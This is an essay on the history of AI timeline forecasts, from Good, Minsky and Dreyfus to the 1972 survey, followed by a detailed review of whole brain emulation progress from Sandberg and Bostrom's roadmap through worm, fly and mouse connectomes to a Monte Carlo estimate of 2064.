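Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a much higher standard than human-level machine intelligence, but Good thought that one would soon follow the other, because a sufficiently good machine could design a better one. He called what would follow an "explosion".

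Good's twenty-year forecast from 1959 was conditional on somebody building the machine within a hundred years. He considered that "odds on", meaning more likely than not, so he left open the possibility that it would take more than a century or never happen.

In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He thought a machine equal to an ordinary baby would then cost many times as much, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more. Teachers could educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. He estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

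Moravec later used much the same evolutionary history to explain why seeing and moving are so hard to program. Good used it to argue that most of the work would be in reaching the level of a lizard. This was perceptive, but his argument doesn't show how long that would take. He called the year 1978 a guess.

Good's forecasts also show that early optimism did not depend on symbolic AI. The perceptrons in the title of his 1959 lecture were simple networks of artificial neurons. His best-known work, *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), says in its abstract that designing such a machine requires a better understanding of "the human brain or human thought or both". He finished the text in May 1964, slightly before the 1965 date that people give its forecast. About twenty of its roughly fifty pages deal with cell assemblies, an idea he adapted from the psychologist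 Donald Hebb, who had suggested that groups of connected neurons act together to represent things. Good expected that man would probably build the machine "in his own image".

He wanted to find the brain's principles, not copy a particular brain, so he wasn't proposing whole brain emulation. He accepted claim (a), that researchers can find those principles without a map, but disagreed with Newell and Simon about where to look.

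### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

In 1961, Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The prediction was optimistic but cautiously worded, and its deadline was distant, since Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016.

Minsky was bolder in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s. The forecast was badly wrong. Of the undisputed forecasts by the leading symbolic researchers, it comes closest to a confident prediction of human-level machine intelligence.

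*Life* magazine published a more extreme prediction in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

Minsky denied saying it. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal to the article, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". His colleague Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach. The article is about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Darrach misspelled its name and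 called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months unaided, when according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Nobody has produced Minsky's rebuttal, and his own account of what he believed in 1970 is hard to confirm. He said later that he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of this line only to 1981, and a similar remark by McCarthy only to 1977, when McCarthy said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, meaning that insight had to come before sustained work. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, so both men may have become more cautious between the 1960s and the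 late 1970s.

The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast by Minsky. His words from 1967 are strong enough evidence of his optimism.

### The cautious voices

Other researchers expected slower progress. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a widely read 1960 paper by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, described a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that thought machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. This left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

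Shannon's caution carries more weight because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961 he observed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly, which is the basic idea of whole brain emulation. But the imitation might be very slow, and it would first require a complete description of the brain, which nobody could give. He added that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job, and that inventing one might require "very penetrating insights".

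Two years later Shannon compared three lines of research. The logical approach seeks a procedure guaranteed to solve every problem of a given class. The heuristic approach was in its infancy, and he expected remarkable advances in ten or twenty years. He thought the neurological approach had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough. So Shannon, too, expected programs to make progress sooner than models of the brain, but he did not think this progress would amount to human-level machine intelligence. He wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

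The optimists also failed to persuade some people who heard them in person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke at the same 1961 event and stressed the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was not at all converted, and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

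All these quotations come from people who chose to speak about the future. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no timetable for human-level machine intelligence, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. A survey avoids some of this problem, but nobody is known to have conducted one until 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported the results the following year. The 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser gives their answers to the question of when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

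| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Only about a quarter shared the twenty-year view, and the largest group chose the longest wait. MIRI considers this sample more representative than those of most later surveys and says the largest group did well. The fifty years ended in 2022 without such a machine, so the other two groups were wrong. But "more than 50 years" was an easy forecast to get right, because it covers every date after 2022.

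The survey can't show what a typical researcher believed in 1960, because by 1972 the field had been through several disappointments and some respondents had probably lengthened their estimates, as Good had done. The organisers apparently didn't ask how confident respondents were. Even so, a majority expected adult human-level intelligence within fifty years.

### Why twenty years seemed plausible

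The early programs did things that people associated with high intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues point out that computers were already doing mathematical work that only very capable people had done before, so it seemed natural to expect that they would soon manage something as ordinary as understanding English. Researchers judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it, and Armstrong and colleagues see no reason why anyone in 1955 should have doubted that measure.

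By 1973 researchers who built robots had good reason to doubt that everyday physical skills were simple. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) used a comparison to chess to explain why people underestimate these skills. An amateur chess player can see that grandmasters know something he doesn't. But nobody is an amateur at moving around a room or putting objects together by hand and eye, because everyone has practised these skills for most of their waking life. Everyone is a grandmaster at them without knowing it, and so "thinks that what seems subjectively simple is objectively so". Michie called experience of robotics research "a swift and certain cure" for this mistake.

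Chess encouraged a second mistake, which was to treat the essence of great chess as the core of human intellectual behaviour. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled in 1983 that young researchers held this belief in the 1950s and 1960s. They thought that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that principles isolated in chess, which was as easy a place to find them as any, could be applied elsewhere. On that view, a chess champion within ten years would be much of the way to a general thinking machine. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted contrary evidence in people, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could also excel at chess without general intelligence, since it beat Kasparov and could do nothing else.

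The researchers also expected help from psychology. It was hard to see how anyone could program a machine to think without knowing how people do it. According to the journalist Harvey Newquist's history of the field, most researchers at first considered this a minor problem that somebody would solve within a few years. Simon's prediction about psychological theories fits this view, since he believed that programs like the Logic Theorist were already explaining human thought. He expected the same work to produce both the machines and the understanding needed to improve them.

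The researchers' own careers must have encouraged them too. Some of the Dartmouth organisers had spent years building simple models of complicated problems and getting useful results. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they saw intelligence as another problem of the same kind. It was reasonable to draw on this experience, but it came only from problems that had turned out to be solvable.

### One bit for seven billion synapses

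None of this reasoning involved the size of the brain. A rough calculation with the IBM 701, on which Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954, shows an enormous gap between the brain and the computers of the time. The machine had 73,728 bits of memory.

Suppose the brain has about 5 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and that each stores just one bit. Then

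5 × 10^14 ÷ 73,728 ≈ 6.8 × 10^9,

so the computer had one bit for roughly every seven billion synapses. One bit per synapse is probably too low, since synapses vary in strength, and a higher figure would widen the gap. On the other hand, the 701 could also use slower storage such as magnetic tape, which the calculation leaves out.

Hardware was improving, so researchers did not have to reach human-level intelligence on a 701. But if memory had doubled every year for twenty years, it would have grown by a factor of about a million, and the resulting computer would still have had only one bit for about every 6,500 synapses. The twenty-year forecasts therefore relied on claim (b) even if forecasters expected hardware to improve that quickly.

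People could have done a version of this calculation at the time. Shannon wrote in 1963 that the brain had about ten billion neurons, less than an eighth of the actual number, while the simulated nets of the day had a few thousand at most. Even if each neuron needed only one bit, the 701 had just one bit of memory for every 136,000 of Shannon's ten billion neurons.

The optimists sometimes considered the issue. In 1961 Minsky said that the IBM 704, a successor to the 701, might possibly be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704, according to a comparison cited by Muehlhauser. Minsky was treating a very strong form of claim (b) as a real possibility, but neither he nor the Dartmouth organisers supported the claim with an estimate of what a brain does.

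Some evidence supported claim (b), because a computer with a tiny fraction of a brain's memory could do arithmetic faster than any person. But arithmetic, like the Logic Theorist's proofs, is a task that people can state exactly, and such tasks may need the least machinery.

### Dreyfus's attack and the field's reply

The librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on AI in 1961. He relied largely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and Muehlhauser found the argument unpersuasive. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a much better critique for the RAND Corporation, which had hired him for a summer. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had worked hard at turning base metals into gold without a sound theory.

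Dreyfus claimed that the field kept repeating a pattern in which researchers had an early success and made large claims, then ran into unexpected difficulties and were disappointed. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He also argued that people recognise objects through unconscious processes, use context to decide what matters, and resolve ambiguities in language that would defeat a computer.

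Machine translation soon supplied an example. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text had been achieved and that none was expected soon, and the US government cancelled its funding. Michie later blamed the projects' assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He illustrated the problem with a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. City councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". English speakers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about councils and revolutions to tell who is meant. A translator often needs the same knowledge, because in some languages the word for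 "they" depends on whom it refers to.

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus set out four assumptions that he thought researchers were treating as axioms:

- Biological: the brain works through something like on-off switches.
- Psychological: the mind follows formal rules for processing information.
- Epistemological: people can state all knowledge formally.
- Ontological: the world consists of independent facts.

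The symbolic shortcut doesn't depend on the first two assumptions, since a machine might work by rules even if brains do not, as McCarthy maintained. It does depend on something close to the third, because programmers can't enter knowledge that nobody can write down. Dreyfus's case against the third assumption threatened claim (a) more directly than the rest of his critique did.

Dreyfus went wrong when he treated these difficulties as limits on what computers could do. He suggested in 1965 that the boundary "may be near", that nobody could then do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the long-run hope was "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues reply that digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They also criticise his distrust of heuristics and his failure to foresee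 that researchers would develop new methods. Muehlhauser, who is more forgiving, thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he often meant one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time. On this reading, many of Dreyfus's claims hold up, but they apply to only one kind of shortcut and leave open whether another would work.

Most AI researchers reacted with anger or ridicule. Simon called the report "garbage" and resented the RAND name on it. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, dismissed a third of it as gossip. He also arranged for Dreyfus, who had mocked how badly computers played chess, to play a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. The loss embarrassed him but had no bearing on whether a program could understand a sentence about city councilmen. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him.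 Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus's arguments in print, and often misrepresented them when they did. Crevier thought that researchers might have acted on Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI research, and on the basis of it the British government ended support for such research in all but two universities. Around the same time the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding, and the Mansfield Amendment required it to favour projects with a military purpose over basic research. Funding for neural networks had already dwindled after Minsky and Papert published a 1969 book proving limits on what simple networks could do. The cuts therefore affected both symbolic researchers and those who took their ideas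 from the brain.

Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, described the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory when he visited in 1974. The mood there changed a few years later, when researchers found that the methods behind their simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

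Expectations changed more clearly than budgets did. Muehlhauser's sources all agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level machine intelligence would be. Many turned from general problem solvers to expert systems. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992.

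### Was the Dartmouth plan unreasonable?

Armstrong and colleagues warn against judging the founders of AI with hindsight, and try to assess the Dartmouth proposal using only what people knew in 1955. The four organisers were as close to experts as anyone could be on a machine that did not exist. They had broken the problem into parts, and they knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Logic and information theory had recently made great progress. A careful outsider would have had more reason to believe them than to believe Dreyfus ten years later, because Dreyfus had no background in computing and contradicted the people who did.

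Muehlhauser is less sure that the optimists deserved to win the argument. He guesses that he might have shared their optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of serious study, especially if he had read Dreyfus. The two judgements are compatible, because he is considering forecasts of human-level machine intelligence within a few decades, while the Dartmouth organisers promised only progress in a summer.

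Armstrong and colleagues fault the proposal for overconfidence. Philosophers had been pointing out the subtleties of the mind for centuries, and formal models might have succeeded only on the easy problems. The organisers understood words such as "abstraction" informally and could capture part of that understanding in a model, so they seem to have assumed they could capture the rest. But in 1955 nobody had solid grounds for calling the tasks on their list unfeasible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the plan would have seemed ideal if the organisers had admitted they did not know which parts would be easy and which would be hard.

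## How a brain would be emulated, and how far the work has come

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what it would take to produce a complete description of a brain and run it. Shannon had remarked almost half a century earlier that copying a brain would first require such a description. The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with specialists in microscopy, neurobiology and computing. In its three stages, engineers would scan a brain, translate the scan into a software model, and simulate the model together with a body and surroundings.

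### Scanning

To scan a brain, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its fine structure, embed it in plastic, and cut it into extremely thin slices. They photograph the slices with an electron microscope, producing an enormous stack of images. The process destroys the brain, so they would have to do it after the person had died. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered ways of scanning a living brain, but concentrated on slicing because it is technically the simplest approach.

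The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are only about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. To follow them, engineers would need a microscope that shows details of about 5 nanometres. At the resolution that most workshop participants thought necessary, a human brain would fill about 1.4 × 10^21 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At one byte per voxel, the raw images would take up 1.4 billion terabytes. The engineers could process each batch of slices and then delete the images, so they would not have to keep all of this data.

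Electron microscopes could already show synapses clearly in 2008, so the difficulty was scale. A human brain would have to be cut into millions of slices with few losses, because a damaged slice interrupts every fibre that passes through it. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which molecules cells contain, although they show the cells' shapes. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, may help. Researchers make the tissue swell until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the method now resolves details of about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex.

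Scanning dead tissue would also fail if a mind depended on the exact pattern of electrical activity at a given moment, because the tissue would not preserve that pattern. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such dependence very unlikely, but it would rule out most of the scanning methods they discussed.

### Translation

The translation stage turns the images into a database of neurons and synapses, with numbers that specify how each one responds to signals. Software first aligns the slices and corrects distortions. It then traces the outline of every cell, finds the synapses and identifies each neuron's type. Finally, it has to choose a mathematical model for each part and set the model's parameters.

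In 2008 people did most tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre, about the size of a grain of sand, contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing that much brain would have taken between 500,000 and a million person-years. Machine learning now does most of the tracing, and people check and correct the result, a step called proofreading. This has made reconstruction much cheaper. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the full cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae.

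The software still sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two neurons that only touch. Such an error near the start of a long axon can send all the signals beyond it to the wrong cells.

Setting the parameters is a deeper problem. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a database by the neuroscientist Henry Markram that describes neurons from the neocortex with 234 geometric measurements, 135 electrical ones and 51 genetic ones. Images supply the geometry and some clues to the rest. Synapses whose two sides look different mostly excite the receiving cell, while symmetrical ones mostly inhibit it. But in 2008 nobody knew whether a synapse's strength or the chemical it releases can be inferred from its shape, and Sandberg and Bostrom called this one of the major unresolved issues for emulation. In 2025, the problem of inferring function from structure was still unsolved.

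Armstrong and colleagues think grind may be enough for emulation. Their view fits scanning and tracing well, but it fits the parameters less well. If the images do not contain the information needed to set the parameters, more imaging will not help, and researchers may need a new idea to get that information another way.

### Simulation

In the last stage, a computer repeatedly calculates what every part of the finished model does next. The output is behaviour, so the model needs a body, either a robot or a simulated one, and surroundings to respond to. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would need several hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model itself would need.

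The computer may be too slow, run out of memory, or lose time moving signals between its processors. These failures are easier to notice than whether a model that runs smoothly is a good copy. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect emulation would soon behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that it behave as the original might have under the same noise, and they want researchers to develop tests for this at every stage.

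They also distinguish degrees of success. A modest success would be a model that produces some typical brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one would show the full range of human behaviour and learning, and a still better one would also have the memories and skills of the person whose brain it was. Human-level machine intelligence requires the second of these, but the copy would not have to be recognisable as a particular person.

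### How much detail is enough

Emulation is possible only if engineers can leave out the finest details. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that events at a large scale do not depend on exactly what happens at a much smaller one. Computers have this property, so a programmer can reproduce an old games console by copying what happens to its bits and ignoring the electrons in its circuits. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If brains lack it too, a simplified model cannot emulate them.

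Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, so the roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail. For most of them, it gives the storage and processing power needed to emulate a human brain, and a range for the year when a computer that powerful would cost $1 million. The earlier year in each range is based on how fast supercomputing had been getting cheaper, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers. FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second.

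| Level | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) | Year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing at a high level, as in "classic AI" | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
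| 5 | Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Level 6 plus proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | Level 7 plus the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Level 8 plus where the complexes are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
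| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

The processing requirement rises so steeply because it is the product of three numbers, and all three can grow as the model becomes more detailed. They are the number of parts, the operations needed to update each part once, and the updates per second. Level 3 has 10^13 connections, each of which takes one operation to update, 100 times a second:

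10^13 × 1 × 10^2 = 10^15 FLOP/s.

Level 5 divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments. Each takes about 1,000 operations to update because the computer has to solve equations for its electrical currents, and these change so quickly that it needs 10,000 updates a second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

There are 100 times as many parts, 1,000 times as many operations per update and 100 times as many updates, so the computing requirement is ten million times larger. Storage grows only 200-fold between the same two levels, because updating a variable more often takes no extra memory.

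Each additional factor of ten delays the date when emulation becomes affordable by about four to six years. Moving from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds 14 to 26 years. When the organisers polled the workshop informally, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The question was still open a decade later, when *Replication Ethics* (2017) listed among the unknowns whether a description of neurons and synapses can explain how a brain functions.

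So far, the later dates have proved more accurate. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings level 4 forward to about 2008 on the supercomputer trend and 2023 on the trend for ordinary computers. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer officially confirmed to reach 10^18 FLOP/s. It cost about $600 million. If the slower trend continues, a billion-dollar computer for level 5 will arrive in about 2049. Chips designed for AI do more operations per dollar at lower precision, so an emulation that could tolerate the lower precision might come sooner.

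Symbolic AI is at the top of the table, at level 1. A builder there needs little computing power but has to know what the brain's systems compute, which nobody knows. Near the bottom, a builder needs to know only physics and chemistry but would need an impossibly large computer. Researchers working on emulation are looking for a level in between, where they understand the parts well enough and have enough computing power to run them. Claim (b), that most of the brain's processing is dispensable, in effect assumes that intelligence does not require going far down the table.

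### Why the map of the worm was not a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published its connectome, the map of its neurons and the synapses between them, in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was not powerful enough, so they traced the neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

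A connectome of this kind shows which neurons can influence one another, but leaves out much of what determines whether they do. For example, a touch-sensitive neuron might connect to one cell that makes the worm crawl forwards and another that makes it reverse. The connectome shows both connections, but to predict how the worm will respond to a touch, a modeller also needs to know how strong each synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers have tried to estimate strength from the number of slices each synapse spans, but this measures the synapse's size rather than its effect.

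The chemistry of the cells matters too. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse. Some act within seconds, others over hours. In an experiment described in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, largely because of signalling outside the synapses. This is direct evidence that even an accurate map of the wiring can give wrong predictions.

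The map also contains no rules for learning. A worm that has found food near a certain smell becomes more attracted to that smell, but a model based on the connectome alone would not change with experience, because a connectome records the connections at one moment.

Another limitation of White's map is that his team assembled it from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Researchers later found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the original map is closer to a typical worm than to any individual. There are now about ten connectomes from separate animals, but the best recordings of neural activity cover only about half of a single worm's neurons at once.

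Modellers have tried to work around these gaps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates neurons, muscles and a body. Its published model could crawl, but had no feedback from the body to the nervous system. Its builders had to borrow values from other species for many ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects a detailed model of 136 neurons to a body with 96 muscles, and the body's surroundings also affect the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. The team adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, because they could not read the strength of the synapses from a map. They checked individual cell models against electrical measurements for only five neurons. The result shows that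 a brain-like model can control a body, but other settings might have fitted the same recordings equally well. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one kind of behaviour.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the worms' biophysics. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would not be an emulation, because they learn patterns in the activity without reproducing its causes.

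Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that they saw no apparent obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. People have tried, but forty years after the first map of the worm's connectome, there is still no complete emulation of the worm. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If the plan succeeds, it will show how much information a modeller has to add to a connectome.

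### Fruit flies and fish

An adult fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, several hundred times as many as the worm's whole body. Researchers have completed and proofread connectomes of a female fly's brain and of a male's entire central nervous system. A single graphics processor can run a simplified model of a nervous system this size, so hardware is no longer an obstacle to emulating insect brains.

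Models that use the fly's whole connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. This success was not guaranteed, because the worm's wiring predicts its neural signals badly. It suggests that a wiring map can predict much of a circuit's activity when the circuit connects a sensation fairly directly to a movement. However, predicting which neurons respond to food falls short of simulating a fly that looks for food, eats it and remembers where it was. Most models still leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave and, for example, make food more attractive to a hungry fly.

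Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can watch about 80 per cent of a living larva's brain at work. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see the synapses, and are now correcting the reconstructions. A partial model based on wiring has predicted the activity that holds the eyes steady. Other models, with simulated bodies, reproduce how a larva swims along with a moving pattern. The fish may be the better test of emulation, because researchers could compare the wiring and activity of the same individual.

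For the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Niccolò Zanichelli and four colleagues scored published models of worms, fish, flies, mice and people on ten features. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress may partly reflect how few people have tried. According to a summary of the report, researchers might faithfully capture a brain of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

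### Mice and people

In 2025 the MICrONS project published the largest piece of mouse brain yet reconstructed in full detail, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that makes up about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In 2008 the practical limit was about a tenth of a cubic millimetre, so the record volume grew roughly tenfold in 17 years. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain.

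In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of the cost of imaging and proofreading all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading, in which people check the software's work, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total comes to about $100 to $300 per neuron.

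Better software could lower the cost of a mouse connectome more than better microscopes could. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the latest methods reduce some important errors by a factor of ten or more, and bring the cost of proofreading cubic-millimetre volumes down to about the cost of imaging them. If the same held for a whole brain, a mouse connectome would cost perhaps $400 million to $600 million. Nobody has yet shown that it does, and mouse neurons have long axons that small samples cut off.

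A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, at least 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

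Computers are closer to what emulation requires. Emulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single top graphics processor can supply. It would also take one or two terabytes of memory. Each processor has only 0.288 terabytes, so engineers would need to connect at least four to seven of them. Moving signals between processors quickly enough is now a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic.

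Teams have also run simulations approaching the size of the human brain on large clusters of processors. These simulations test the computers and use greatly simplified biology. They can't use a real person's wiring because nobody has a human connectome. A computer that can update 86 billion artificial neurons won't behave like a person unless someone knows how to connect them and what each one should do.

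Recording the activity of a large brain may always be harder than mapping its structure, because the brain has to survive the recording, while mapping is done on dead tissue and can take as long as needed. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain's total. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals. This would supply the parameters that images leave out. The strategy depends on the rules carrying over from one animal to another, and worms are an awkward source because many of their neurons don't produce the spikes that mammalian neurons use.

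### The Human Brain Project

The best-funded attempt to simulate a mammal's brain began in Switzerland in 2005, when Markram started the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a human brain could be built in ten years. In 2013 the European Union started the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. It was also meant to give neuroscientists shared computing facilities and data.

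In 2015 Markram's team published a digital reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. They had measured some of its cells and connections and used rules to fill in the rest. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity found in real tissue, but it did not control a body or learn a task. By the time the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, simulation software and EBRAINS, an online research service that still operates, but no simulated human brain or working simulated mouse.

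One respondent to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) wrote that projects such as the EBRAINS branch "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". The project is hard to interpret as a test of emulation, though, because it had no complete mammalian connectome to work from and started on simulation before anyone had finished scanning and translation. Its failure is weak evidence about whether a copy made from a good scan would run, and better evidence about the reliability of forecasts. Markram's ten-year forecast was as far off as Simon's twenty-year one, even though Markram was trying to follow the brain closely and Simon was trying to do without it.

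### Where the date 2064 comes from

The most careful attempt to date human brain emulation is Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, and each needed three things before emulation could arrive:

- Hardware: the model drew a level of detail centred on level 5, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future trend in computing power. These gave the year in which the budget could buy a large enough computer.
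- Scanning: serious work on scanning a whole brain began at a random time in the next 30 years, then took about ten years, with a wide spread.
- Neuroscience: researchers learned to turn scans into working models. Sandberg gave this the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he found it the hardest to estimate.

Emulation arrived in the year when the last of three requirements, hardware, neuroscience and scanning, was ready. Among the scenarios in which it arrived at all, the median year was 2064. A quarter of these arrivals came before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

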